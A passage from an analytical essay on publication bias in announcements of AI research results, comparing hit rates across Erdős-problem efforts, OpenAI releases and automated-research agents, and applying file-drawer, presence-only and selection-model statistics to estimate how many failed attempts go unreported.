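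OpenAI's total implies that about 91 per cent of the problems led to no published result. Marcus (2026) therefore went too far in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* when he complained, the day after the release, that "we know nothing about the failure rate". He had a better case on the procedure, since he could not tell whether the model wrote each proof in one go or revised it repeatedly with help from Lean.

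Even with these gaps, the total changes how the release looks, because roughly ten out of every eleven problems produced nothing that OpenAI chose to publish. Leech and colleagues wondered whether 6 October was the biggest single day in the history of mathematics, and a reader of the 722 papers alone could easily conclude that the model solves most of what it tries.

Other rates for OpenAI's models differ widely from this 9 per cent. Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45 per cent from an earlier announcement. For the ten results of August there is only a rumour, passed on in September by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), that OpenAI tried about 500 problems. That would be a hit rate of 2 per cent. The three rates are hard to explain as one company's progress, but differences in the problems, budgets and standards could explain them.

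### Counted attempts in machine-learning research

In machine learning, researchers have counted both whole papers and single changes to a program. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proposes a hypothesis, tests it in experiments and writes up the results. Its developers, led by the Tokyo company Sakana AI, submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. One scored high enough with reviewers to be accepted, and the developers withdrew it before publication, as planned.

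One of three papers written entirely by Sakana AI's system and submitted to a conference workshop passed peer review. People had picked the three from a larger number that the system had generated, so an estimate of how often it writes an acceptable paper should also count the unsubmitted ones. Workshops accept a larger share of submissions than the main conference, and Sakana AI judged that none of the three would have met the main conference's standard. Even if the three were a random sample of the system's papers, the sample is so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the acceptance rate would run from about 1 to 91 per cent.

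Experiment loops produce far larger counts. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, released a program called *autoresearch*. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and measures how well the model predicts unseen text. The agent keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise restores the previous version. A log automatically records every experiment, including the failures, as kept, discarded or crashed.

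Karpathy reported that an agent tried some 700 changes in about two days and found about 20 that helped, or roughly 3 per cent. Together, these changes cut the time needed to train a larger model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a saving of 11 per cent. Someone who heard only about the saving might think the agent's ideas were consistently good. The discarded changes mattered little in practice because each test took five minutes.

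An agent's success rate in such a loop usually falls over time even if its ability doesn't change, because it finds the easy improvements first and every kept change raises the score that the next one has to beat. Some changes also pass by luck, since two runs of the same code can score slightly differently. Karpathy guarded against this by retesting the changes on the larger model, where they still helped.

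Prime Intellect's two agents made about 10,000 runs, but a run can test a new idea, repeat an old one or adjust a single setting, so the hit rate per run would be a poor measure of how many of their ideas were good. To calculate a rate per idea, someone would have to read the logs and group the runs.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The table gathers the rates from all these programmes. A dash marks a figure that isn't available here.

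| Programme | What it tried | Budget per attempt | What counts as a hit | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | 700 Erdős problems | one prompt | correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Aletheia | the same 700 | one prompt | apparently new answer, at least in part | 5 | 0.7% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 Erdős statements in Lean | — | Lean proof or disproof | 9 | 2.5% |
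| Ivanisvili and Mars Seven | logged attempts at Erdős problems | — | success as the database records it | — | 1–2% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 problems | about 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro (average for successes) | solution or substantial progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | the same 4,000 | as above | full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 3 selected papers | — | scores high enough for a workshop | 1 | 33% |
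| Karpathy's *autoresearch* | about 700 code changes | 5 minutes of training | better score than the current best | about 20 | 3% |

Adding up the mathematical rows gives a combined hit rate that no system has on any real set of problems. Aletheia's 13 answers, the nine statements and OpenAI's 372 results make 394 hits in 5,053 attempts, or 7.8 per cent. OpenAI supplied four-fifths of the attempts, so this rate mostly reflects its results. Counting only Aletheia's five new answers and OpenAI's full solutions, along with the nine statements, lowers the combined rate to 4.9 per cent.

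The attempts also overlap. Aletheia and the agent of Tsoukalas and colleagues both worked on Bloom's collection, and the database covers it too, so one easy problem can appear as a hit in several rows. The collection also keeps changing. It held 1,179 problems, 483 of them solved, when Feng and colleagues wrote their paper. By August 2026 it held 1,217, and 565 were no longer open. If the easier problems were solved first, a model that scores 2 per cent on today's open problems is better than one that scored 2 per cent in December 2025. FrontierMath Erdős avoids this by giving every model the same fixed list.

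Comparisons within a single programme are safer than comparisons between programmes. The fall from 63 to 13 to 5 in Aletheia's results is informative because the model, the problems and the budget stayed the same while the standard became stricter. Between programmes, all four usually change. These programmes are also not a random sample of AI research, because each chose to publish how many problems it tried. Google DeepMind did so in a paper that warned against overexcitement, and OpenAI did so alongside its largest set of results. Laboratories that tried hundreds of problems and solved none may have published nothing.

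## Why a list of successes does not determine the hit rate

Willison asked how many problems OpenAI tried without success before its August announcement, and there is still no confirmed answer. Readers can't work out the number from the successes, even if they wait for a longer list, because very different hit rates can produce the same list.

### One number and three unknowns

Let *N* be the number of attempts a developer makes, *p* the hit rate, and *r* the reporting probability of a hit. On average the attempts produce *N* × *p* hits, and the developer announces a share *r* of those. Failures never appear. The expected number of announced wins is therefore

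*N* × *p* × *r*.

The reader wants to know *p* but sees only the number of announced wins, which equals this product apart from chance variation. Any value of *p* above zero can fit that number if the other two factors compensate. Here are four ways to get ten announced wins.

| Attempts | Hit rate | Share of hits announced | Expected announced wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| 100 | 20% | 50% | 10 |
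| 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 100% | 10 |

A laboratory that solves all of its 1,000 problems and announces each solution with a probability of 1 per cent has about a 13 per cent chance of announcing exactly ten. The chance is the same for a laboratory that solves each of its 1,000 problems with a probability of 1 per cent and announces every solution. Ten announced successes are therefore equally consistent with a hit rate of 100 per cent and a hit rate of 1 per cent.

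A laboratory that made ten attempts and succeeded every time would announce ten wins with certainty, so it fits the list better still. But an analyst who always chose the best-fitting number of attempts would give every developer a perfect record, because a list of any length fits best if the developer made exactly that many attempts and never failed. The better fit also disappears if the number of attempts is partly a matter of chance. Suppose it follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. An average of ten attempts with a hit rate of 100 per cent then gives exactly ten wins with the same probability as an average of 1,000 attempts with a hit rate of 1 per cent.

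Statisticians call a quantity "identified" if unlimited data of a given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. Announcements alone do not identify the hit rate. A list ten times as long would make the estimate of the product more precise, but it would not narrow the range of possible hit rates. The reporting probability is also unknown, since OpenAI may have left other solutions out of its selection of ten.

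### Truncated and censored records

*The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference* (Scargle, 1999) repeats an old story about Diagoras of Melos. Greek sailors who survived a shipwreck hung their portraits in a temple on Samothrace to thank the god of the sea. When someone offered the portraits as proof that the gods intervene in human affairs, Diagoras asked where the portraits of the drowned were.

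The temple's data were truncated, meaning that the excluded cases left no trace. A visitor could not tell how many sailors had drowned, or even how many had been shipwrecked. If a harbour master had kept a list of everyone aboard the wrecked ships, the data would have been censored instead. The visitor could then have counted the excluded cases, the sailors without portraits, but could not have known which of them had drowned and which had got home and never paid for a portrait.

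OpenAI's August results are truncated data, while its October release is close to censored data because the company gave a rough total, *N*, of the problems it tried. In October, 9.3 per cent of those problems led to a published result. That figure is the hit rate, *p*, multiplied by the share of hits that OpenAI published, *r*. Since *r* can't exceed 100 per cent, the hit rate must be at least 9.3 per cent, if partial results count as hits. If OpenAI published only half of its hits, the rate would be 18.6 per cent. A reader who thinks OpenAI had little reason to withhold solutions can take 9.3 per cent as the estimate. For August, the count of ten is consistent with any hit rate above zero.

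Truncation is easier to correct for when researchers measure the size of an effect. A study's z-score is the number of standard errors by which its result differs from no effect. In Rosenthal's extreme case, the published studies are the ones whose z-scores exceed 1.645, the usual threshold for significance in a one-sided test, by luck alone. Scargle calculates that these scores average about 2.06. A real effect would change the average and spread of the published scores, so a statistician who assumes a bell curve can use them to estimate the missing scores. A list of wins doesn't allow this because every win has the same value. The share of successes on the list is 100 per cent whether the hit rate is 90 per cent or 0.9 per cent.

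### Does the list of open problems fill the gap?

Someone could object that failures in mathematics are visible even when developers don't report them. Bloom's website listed 652 open Erdős problems in August 2026. If a developer announced solutions to ten of them, anyone could see the other 642.

Outsiders could not see why each of the 642 problems was still open. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) surveys the branch of machine learning that deals with such lists, in which some positive cases are labelled and all other cases are unlabelled. An unlabelled case may be a true negative or a positive that nobody labelled. In a list of open problems, it may also be a problem the model never tried.

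Ecologists have worked with this kind of data for decades. Museum collections and volunteers' sightings show where people found a species but seldom where they looked and found nothing, so ecologists call these records "presence-only". To interpret them, they add a background sample of places where they know the rainfall and vegetation but not whether the species is present. Comparing the sightings with this sample can show which conditions the species prefers. The list of open problems corresponds to the background sample.

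A list of sightings cannot show how common a species is. Fithian and Hastie (2012), in *Finite-sample equivalence in statistical models for presence-only data*, explain that presence-only data allow estimates of relative but not absolute abundance. The number of sightings depends on how many animals there are and on the chance that someone reports each one. If there were twice as many animals and each was half as likely to be reported, the expected number of sightings would be the same. Some of the standard models do estimate the total population, but *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (2014) notes that this estimate always equals the number of records in the data set. If an analyst fitted such a model to ten announced wins, it would estimate that there had been ten wins in total.

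Relative rates are still useful. Suppose a developer announces eight solutions in number theory and two in geometry. If it tried the same number of problems in each field and was equally willing to announce the results, its hit rate in number theory was about four times as high, though the actual rates could have been 80 and 20 per cent or 0.8 and 0.2 per cent. But if it tried four times as many problems in number theory, the rates were the same. Ecologists face this difficulty when observers visit some places more than others. Developers choose which problems on the Erdős list to try, so their effort is probably uneven.

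#### A dispute over the absolute level

Ward, Hastie and colleagues proved in *Presence-Only Data and the EM Algorithm* (2009) that presence-only data identify the share of occupied places only if the analyst puts unrealistic restrictions on the model's form. In *Likelihood analysis of species occurrence probability from presence-only data* (2012), Royle and colleagues challenged the belief that this share could not be estimated. They showed that ordinary likelihood methods can identify the probability of occurrence if the recorded locations are a random sample and the chance of detection is constant. They tried the method on simulated data and on the North American Breeding Bird Survey, and criticised the popular program MAXENT for producing an index that is not directly related to that probability.

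Hastie and Fithian replied in *Inference from presence-only data* (2013) that the method works only because of a further assumption about the shape of the curve that links conditions to occurrence. An example with research problems shows how much the method depends on this assumption. Suppose a list contains equal numbers of hard, medium and easy problems, and the developer tried all of them and announced 10, 20 and 30 solutions respectively. If the developer was equally willing to announce solutions at every level of difficulty, the three hit rates are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3.

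Now assume a logistic curve, the usual choice, in which each step towards easier problems multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The only hit rates for hard, medium and easy problems that fit this curve and stay in the ratio 1:2:3 are 25, 50 and 75 per cent, with odds of 1 to 3, 1 to 1 and 3 to 1. The analyst would report an average hit rate of 50 per cent, but that figure comes from the choice of curve. If the rates rise in a straight line instead, 1, 2 and 3 per cent would fit just as well, with an average of 2 per cent. Both sets of rates predict the same proportions of hard, medium and easy problems among the successes, so the analyst could not tell which is right from any amount of such data.

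*Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* avoids this problem by combining casual sightings with a planned survey, in which observers also record where a species was absent. The survey can be used to estimate how common the species is overall, and the sightings add detail about where it lives. For AI research, a benchmark with a fixed list of problems could serve the same purpose as the survey.

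### Estimating the rate from labelled and unlabelled cases

Ecologists usually draw their sightings and their background places separately. Computer scientists often have one complete list with labels on some of the positive cases, so they know what share of the list is labeled. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) shows that this can be enough to estimate the share of positives if every positive case has the same chance *c* of being labeled, whatever its features. Elkan and Noto call this assumption "selected completely at random".

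The derivation is short. A case gets a label only if it is positive and someone labels it. The chance that a case with given features has a label is therefore the chance that it is positive, multiplied by *c*. Dividing by *c* gives

chance of being positive = chance of having a label ÷ *c*.

If the developer tried every problem on the list, a label is an announced solution and *c* is the reporting probability *r*. An analyst who doesn't know *c* can still rank problems by how likely the model was to solve them, because dividing every figure by the same constant doesn't change their order, but the analyst needs *c* to estimate the overall hit rate.

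Elkan and Noto estimate *c* by training a classifier to predict which cases have labels, then averaging its predictions over the labelled cases. This works if the features determine whether a case is positive. Any case that looks like a labelled one is then certain to be positive, so the classifier's prediction for it is the chance that a positive case is labelled. To demonstrate the method, they generated 500 positive and 1,000 negative points on a plane and labelled a fifth of the positives. From 20 labelled points they estimated *c* at 0.1928, close to the true value of 0.2.

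Research problems are much harder to tell apart. Two conjectures in the same field may be equally old and have equally short statements, yet a model may solve only one of them. In an extreme case, the classifier cannot tell any of 1,000 problems apart. The model tries them all and solves 100, of which the developer announces 50. The classifier therefore gives every problem a 5 per cent chance of having an announced solution, and the method estimates *c* at 5 per cent, when the true value is 50 per cent. Dividing the announced share of 5 per cent by this estimate gives a hit rate of 100 per cent, ten times the true rate. The method would give 100 per cent here no matter how many problems the model had solved.

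The assumption of random labelling is also doubtful. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that the labelled cases may be the ones that were easier to obtain or more obviously positive. Developers have a different bias, since they are more likely to announce a solution to a famous problem than to an obscure one. Methods for biased labels exist, but according to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, current methods either need an estimate of each positive case's chance of being labelled or make overly restrictive assumptions about the labelling. A developer might be able to estimate those chances for its own results, but outsiders would have to guess.

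Elkan and Noto also tested their methods on a real collection of protein records. Experts' knowledge suggested that about 10 per cent of the 4,906 unlabelled records might be positive. The true figure was 348, or 7 per cent, which the researchers knew from identifying the positives by hand.

### Bounds that don't require guessing the missing results

The economist Charles Manski developed a more cautious approach. The analyst fills in the missing outcomes first with the least favourable values and then with the most favourable, and reports the range instead of estimating those outcomes. Copas and Jackson derived a similar worst-case bound for the average effect in a meta-analysis.

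The hypothetical developer who announces ten solutions from the list of 652 open Erdős problems can't have tried more than 652, so its hit rate per problem was at least 10 in 652, or 1.5 per cent. The rate could also have been 100 per cent, if the developer tried only those ten. The same reasoning produced the floor of 18 per cent for OpenAI's results on the 500 problems that AI models ranked as most important. These floors are rates per problem, not per run, since a developer could have run its model 50 times on each problem. A floor can also be calculated only when the problems come from a fixed list. OpenAI's ten August problems came from many parts of mathematics and computer science, and nobody can count the problems that the company might have tried.

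Knowing how many problems the developer tried narrows the range for a related figure, the share of the whole list that the model could solve if it tried every problem with the same budget. Suppose the developer tried 300 of the 652 problems, and the model solved ten and failed on 290. The share is 1.5 per cent if the model would have failed on all 352 untried problems, and 56 per cent (362 of 652) if it would have solved them all.

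A further assumption can narrow this range. Developers tend to start with the problems that look most promising, so it is reasonable to assume that the untried problems are on average no easier than the ones already tried. The model would then solve at most 3.3 per cent of the untried problems, its rate on those it tried, and the top of the range would fall from 56 to 3.3 per cent.

Only evidence of failures can lower the upper limit on the hit rate. Noam Brown's remark that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success implies at least two failures. If OpenAI had announced all its successes, its hit rate in August was therefore at most 10 in 12, or 83 per cent. That is a very weak limit, but the ten successes alone are compatible with a hit rate of 100 per cent.

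#### Ceilings from the budget

Money also limits the number of attempts. A developer can have made no more attempts than its total spending divided by the minimum cost of an attempt. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million on computing, pays at least $200 for every attempt and announces ten successes. It made at most 5,000 attempts, so its hit rate was at least 0.2 per cent. If it could abandon an attempt after spending $20, the maximum rises to 50,000 attempts and the minimum hit rate falls to 0.02 per cent.

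Epoch AI's runs of Astra on the FrontierMath Erdős conjectures illustrate how loose such a ceiling on the number of runs can be. The runs cost over $220,000 in total, and a benchmark run that reached its spending limit cost about $550. Dividing the total by $550 gives a ceiling of about 400 runs, but Epoch made only about 199, partly because some later runs had larger budgets. With 14 successful runs, that ceiling implies a hit rate of at least 3.5 per cent per run, but the actual rate was 7.0 per cent. The ceiling isn't strict either, because runs that found a solution early cost less than $550. Outsiders can't do this calculation for OpenAI's August results because they don't know the total spending.

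### How many failures would have to be missing?

A reader can also ask how many unreported failures it would take to change the conclusion. Rosenthal proposed this for meta-analysis in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, and statisticians now call the answer the fail-safe *N*. It is the number of hidden studies, with an average effect of zero, that would make a statistically significant combined result no longer significant.

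To combine *k* studies, Rosenthal adds up their z-scores and divides the sum by the square root of *k*. The combined result is significant if it exceeds 1.645. Hidden studies with an average z-score of zero leave the sum as it was but increase the number of studies. Setting the result equal to 1.645 and solving for the number of hidden studies gives

fail-safe *N* = (sum of the z-scores)² ÷ 1.645² − *k*.

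If ten studies each have a z-score of 2, the z-scores sum to 20, so the fail-safe *N* is 400 ÷ 2.706 − 10, or 138 after rounding up. Rosenthal suggested that publication bias was unlikely to matter if *N* exceeded 5*k* + 10, which is 60 for ten studies, so these ten would pass easily.

Rosenthal's method is simple and became very popular. Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos (2014), in *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, counted over 2,000 citations of his paper. They also explain that the method deals with an effect's significance rather than its size, so a reader may learn that the effect is probably above zero without learning how large it would be with the missing studies included. Orwin's 1983 version replaces the significance threshold with an effect size. The analyst chooses a critical value and calculates how many hidden studies would bring the average down to it (Albertine, 2016, *Some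 Methods for Addressing Publication Bias in Statistical Meta-analysis*).

Orwin's version carries over directly to hit rates. Score each win as 1 and each failure as 0, so that the average is the hit rate. If a developer announces *w* wins, the number of hidden failures that would bring the hit rate down to *q* is

*w* × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*.

Ten reported wins are consistent with very different hit rates, depending on how many failures went unreported. The hit rate is 50 per cent if there were 10 hidden failures, 5 per cent if there were 190 (10 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05), and 1 per cent if there were 990.

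In medicine, a reader might well doubt that 190 trials of one treatment had gone unreported, since each would have taken a team months or years. Failed AI runs are much easier to accumulate. At $200 each, 190 of them would cost $38,000, and Epoch recorded about 185 failed runs of Astra on its 68 conjectures alone. Rosenthal's threshold of 60 for ten results would offer no reassurance here. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (2021) describes the fail-safe *N* as a quick check of robustness that neither identifies publication bias nor adjusts for it. The version for hit rates has the same limit. It gives the number of failures that would be needed, but the reader still has to judge whether they exist.

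#### Hidden results are not average ones

Iyengar and Greenhouse (1988), in *Selection Models and the File Drawer Problem*, disputed Rosenthal's assumption that the z-scores of hidden studies average zero. If studies stay hidden because they fell short of significance, the hidden set lacks high z-scores, so its average is below zero when there is no real effect. With the usual significance threshold, the average is about −0.11. Each hidden study therefore lowers the combined result more than Rosenthal assumed, and fewer are needed to overturn it. For the ten studies with a z-score of 2, the number needed falls from 138 to 59, just below Rosenthal's threshold of 60.

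Albertine applied both formulas to six studies of cash payments meant to keep children in school. Rosenthal's formula gave 1,331 hidden studies, and the corrected one gave 292. One study had a z-score of 37, and without it even Rosenthal's formula would give fewer than 200.

The objection predates 1979, the year usually given for the fail-safe *N*. *A brief history of the Fail Safe Number in Applied Research* (2010) traces it to Elashoff, who in 1978 questioned a claim that 65,000 hidden studies would be needed to cancel out the 345 in a review. To show how badly such numbers can mislead, Scargle imagined 1,000 studies in Rosenthal's extreme case, with 50 published and 950 unpublished. Rosenthal's formula implies that about 3,900 hidden studies would be needed to overturn the published finding. A reader who thought that number absurdly high would trust a result that was entirely due to chance.

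Iyengar and Greenhouse's formula gives about 570 for the same case, the number of hidden studies that would bring the combined result down to the edge of significance. Including all 950 studies that were actually hidden brings it down to zero, so Scargle compares two different quantities when he counts 570 as an underestimate of 950. Iyengar and Greenhouse preferred to model the chance of publication with weight functions.

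Rosenthal's assumption made the hidden studies look better than they were, whereas the hit-rate figure of 190 errs in the opposite direction by treating every hidden attempt as a failure. If a share *h* of the hidden attempts were hits, the number of hidden attempts needed to bring the true hit rate for *w* announced wins down to *q* becomes *w* × (1 − *q*) ÷ (*q* − *h*). With *h* at 2 per cent, ten announced wins would need about 317 hidden attempts to bring the true hit rate down to 5 per cent. If 5 per cent or more of the hidden attempts were hits, no number of them would bring it down that far.

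## Selection models: weighting results by their chance of being reported

A fail-safe *N* is the number of hidden failures that would change a conclusion, but it doesn't show whether those failures exist. Selection models describe both the results researchers obtain and the chance that each result becomes public. Statisticians developed them to correct average effects in fields such as medicine and psychology. In AI research, analysts could use them to estimate the true hit rate if some failures become public and they can find out how much more likely developers are to report a success than a failure.

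### The distribution of reported results

*Modelling Publication Bias and p-Hacking* (Moss and De Bin, 2020) explains the idea with an imaginary editor, Alice, who fears that her journal will suffer if it prints many studies that found no effect. Readers see only the studies she publishes, and she publishes each one with a probability that depends on its p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the study's if there were no real effect.

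Let *y* be the result of a study, such as the measured effect of a drug. The true distribution, *f*(*y*), gives the share of all studies that produce each result, whether or not anyone hears of them. The weight, *w*(*y*), is the reporting probability of a study with that result. The product *f*(*y*) × *w*(*y*) is therefore the share of all studies that produce the result *y* and also become public. These products add up to less than one if some studies stay hidden. Dividing them by their total, *W*, makes them add up to one again and gives the distribution of reported results:

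*g*(*y*) = *f*(*y*) × *w*(*y*) ÷ *W*.

For a continuous measurement such as a training time, *f* and *g* are densities and *W* is an integral instead of a sum. Statisticians call *g* the weighted density. *W* is the share of all studies that become public.

An analyst who knows the weights can undo the selection by dividing each reported result by its weight and rescaling, as in the restaurant reviews example. If every result has the same weight, *w* cancels out of the formula, and the reported results are representative however few they are.

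### Sixty wins and ten failures

Suppose that a developer's record shows 60 wins and 10 failures, and that the developer reports every win. Let *r* now stand for the reporting probability of a failure. The ten visible failures represent about 10 ÷ *r* failures in all, so the true hit rate is

60 ÷ (60 + 10 ÷ *r*).

| Reporting probability of a failure | Failures in all | Attempts in all | Hit rate |
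|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 70 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 160 | 37.5% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,060 | 5.7% |

The record looks the same in all three cases, so the analyst has to learn *r* from somewhere else. The small sample of ten failures adds further uncertainty. Even if the analyst knew that *r* was exactly 0.01, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the hit rate would run from roughly 3 to 11 per cent.

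Hidden failures inflate low success rates the most, proportionally. Schimmack (2026), in *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection*, describes 100 studies, 50 of which succeed. If half of the failures stay hidden, the public sees 50 successes in 75 studies, or 67 per cent instead of 50. Hiding half of the failures would raise a true rate of 95 per cent only to 97 per cent, but would nearly double a true rate of 5 per cent, to 9.5 per cent.

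Eberly and Casella (1999), in *Bayesian Estimation of the Number of Unseen Studies in a Meta-Analysis*, used the same reporting rule to estimate the number of unseen studies. In their model, journals publish every significant study and a share *r* of the others, and the analyst tries several values of *r*. But they estimate the chance of a significant result from its frequency among the published studies, which selection has already raised. For the record of 60 wins and 10 failures, with *r* at 0.1, this shortcut implies about 80 attempts (ignoring their prior distribution), while the correct figure is 160.

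#### When no failure gets out

Now suppose that the record shows 60 wins and no failures. If *p* is the true hit rate, the chance that a reported attempt is a win is

*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*).

If the developer never reports failures, this equals 100 per cent for any hit rate above zero, so the record does not identify *p*.

The absence of failures is informative only if the developer would have reported some. If it reports one failure in ten, 60 wins in a row imply a hit rate of at least 66 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If it reports one in a hundred, the minimum falls to 16 per cent.

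Statistical software has the same problem. *Calculation of p values in selmodel*, a discussion on a mailing list for meta-analysts, explains that the best-fitting weight for non-significant results is zero whenever the data contain none. The commenter attributes this to the statistical method, not the program. Hopkins and Viechtbauer, in *An issue with selmodel( type="step")*, discuss an analysis of 22 results, all significant, in which the program printed a weight of 0.0000 without a standard error. It still estimated average effects because the 22 results differed in size, so it could fit a bell curve to them. That is impossible with 60 identical wins.

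### Step functions

In the most common selection models, the weight changes in steps. Hedges's *Modeling Publication Selection Effects in Meta-Analysis* (1992) divides p-values into intervals and gives each its own weight. Its proposed cut-points include 0.01 and 0.05, because researchers treat those values as meaningful. The simplest version has a single cut-point and one unknown weight, λ. American Institutes for Research's *How to Read Step-Function Selection Model Results* (2025) defines λ as the likelihood that a non-significant result is selected, relative to a significant one.

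The analyst gives significant results a weight of 1 and assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve. A computer then searches for the average effect, the spread of effects and the value of λ that together make the reported results most probable.

To see why this can work, suppose the z-scores of 1,000 studies follow a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. About 169 of the studies score above 1.96, the threshold for significance. If journals publish all of these and a tenth of the other 831, readers see about 252 studies with an average z-score of 1.9, almost twice the true average. But the shape of the curve above 1.96 is undistorted, and it fits an average of 1. With that average, 169 significant results imply about 831 below the threshold. Only 83 of those were published, so λ must be about 0.1.

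Rufibach (2018) acknowledges in *Selection models with monotone weight functions in meta analysis* that the estimate depends on the assumed bell curve, which takes the place of the missing data. The estimate can also be very imprecise. Viechtbauer (2020) fitted a model with two cut-points to ten studies, of which three were significant in the expected direction and six fell in the wide middle interval. The weight for the middle interval was 0.028, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.087. If journals had published every significant result, those six studies would represent about 210 studies at the central estimate, and the confidence interval would allow any number from about 70 upwards.

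Vevea and Hedges extended the model in 1995 so that the average effect could depend on features of the studies. For AI research, these might include the field, the budget and the version of the model. Without them, an analyst might mistake a real difference between easy and hard fields for selective reporting. Other versions change the shape of the weights. Rufibach doesn't allow a weight to rise as the p-value rises. *Estimating beta-function selection models in meta-analysis with dependent effects* (Citkowicz, Pustejovsky and Joshi, 2026) replaces the steps with a smooth curve.

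When there are too few studies to estimate the weights, analysts can choose several sets of weights in advance and see how the answer changes, as *Publication Bias in Research Synthesis* (2005) proposed. According to *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026), evidence pooled from many earlier meta-analyses can guide that choice. No comparable evidence exists on how often AI developers report failures.

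### The Copas model

A step function makes reporting depend only on the p-value. In the model that John Copas developed, it depends on a study's precision and, separately, on its result. Carpenter, Rücker and Schwarzer (2009), in *copas*, describe the model as a pair of equations:

result = average effect + spread × ε

reporting score = γ₀ + γ₁ ÷ standard error + δ.

A study becomes public if its reporting score is above zero. The constant γ₀ sets the general level of reporting, and γ₁ determines how much a study's precision raises its score. The terms ε and δ are random, and their correlation, ρ, measures selective reporting. If ρ is zero, a study with a lucky result is no more likely to become public than any other of the same precision, so the average of the reported studies is approximately unbiased. A positive ρ means that lucky results are more likely to become public.

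The data seldom determine all these quantities at once, so the analyst fixes γ₀ and γ₁ at a range of values and estimates the rest. Carpenter and colleagues applied the model to nine trials of phenobarbital, given to pregnant women to prevent brain haemorrhage in premature babies. Without correction, the trials suggest that the drug halves the odds of a haemorrhage. If the least precise trial had a 55 per cent chance of publication, the estimated reduction in the odds is a third, and the model implies about four unpublished trials. If that chance was 37 per cent, the estimated reduction is 17 per cent and no longer statistically significant, and the model implies about nine unpublished trials.

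Carpenter and colleagues prefer the last estimate, because only at that level could chance explain the remaining tendency of small trials to show large benefits. This estimate is consistent with the original reviewers' observation that the two largest trials found no benefit. The software produced a usable summary in about 80 per cent of 157 meta-analyses. It failed mostly where the estimates varied erratically or there was no sign of selection.

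### Learning the weights from the data

Copas and Jackson wrote in 2004 that nobody can estimate the selection process from the observed studies alone. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, prove that the weights are identified, up to a common factor, if the analyst has replications or makes an extra assumption. These positions are compatible because both methods rely on something beyond the published results.

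#### Replications

Suppose every published study has a replication that follows the same procedure and becomes public whatever it finds. Without selective reporting, a successful original with a failed replication would be as common as a failed original with a successful replication, because the order of two identical studies is arbitrary. If the first combination is much more common among published studies, some failed originals must be missing, and the size of the imbalance shows how many are missing relative to the successes.

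The method also works for wins and failures. Suppose that an independent team reruns the developer's model, with the same budget, on all 70 problems in the record of 60 wins and 10 failures. Of the 60 problems it originally solved, the model now solves 40 and fails 20. It should then also have originally failed about 20 problems that it would solve on a rerun. If only two of the ten reported failures turn into wins, the developer reported about one failure in ten, which gives an *r* of 0.1 and a hit rate of 37.5 per cent.

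A real estimate would need far more than two such cases. The calculation also assumes that the developer's decision to report depends only on whether the attempt succeeded. The result would be wrong if the developer were more likely to hide failures on easy problems, where they are embarrassing. Finally, the rerun must use a model that has not learned the published solutions.

Rerunning only the problems a model reportedly solved would not help estimate its success rate. A model that always solves the same 10 of 20 problems and one that always solves the same 10 of 1,000 would both solve all 10 again, though their success rates are 50 and 1 per cent.

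Andrews and Kasy applied their method to replications of 18 laboratory experiments in economics. They estimated that non-significant results were 2.9 per cent as likely as significant ones to enter the data, with a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. The estimate reflects selection for replication as well as publication, because the replicators had picked each paper's most important significant finding. After correction, 12 of the 18 confidence intervals included zero, up from two.

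#### Differing standard errors

Andrews and Kasy's other method needs no replications. It assumes that large and small studies investigate effects of the same size on average. The results of small studies should then look like those of large studies, but with more random scatter. If the small studies include many large effects but hardly any near zero, the gap shows which results went unreported.

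For the economics experiments, this method estimated the relative weight of non-significant results at 3.8 per cent, close to the estimate from replications. The agreement makes the assumption more believable for those experiments, though the standard error was again too large for a precise comparison.

#### Relative weights and hidden attempts

Both methods can determine the reporting probabilities only relative to one another, because multiplying every weight by the same factor also multiplies *W* by that factor and leaves the distribution of reported results unchanged. Andrews and Kasy can estimate that a significant result is 30 times as likely to become public as a non-significant one, but the probabilities could be 90 and 3 per cent or 9 and 0.3 per cent.

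This doesn't affect the hit rate, which depends only on the ratio, but it greatly affects the count of hidden attempts. If the developer with 60 wins and 10 failures reports every win and a tenth of its failures, it made about 160 attempts and hid 90. If it reports a tenth of its wins and a hundredth of its failures, it made about 1,600 attempts, with 600 wins and 1,000 failures, and hid 1,530. The hit rate is 37.5 per cent in both cases. An analyst could estimate the average number of attempts per win, but not how many attempts the developer made or how much it spent in total.

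Dan, Nakano and Hoshino (2026) face the same limit in *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence*, though they use different data. They compare the control groups in published trials with surveys and other outside data on untreated patients. Under their assumptions, the comparison shows how the chance of publication varies with a trial's result, but they need trial registries to determine how high that chance is overall.

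### What a leaderboard would have to supply

The models differ in what they assume about the results and about how results become public.

| Model | Assumption about results | Assumption about reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Step function | True effects follow a bell curve; standard errors are known | Depends only on the p-value, with the same weights for every study |
| Copas | The same | Depends on precision and, through a correlation, on the result |
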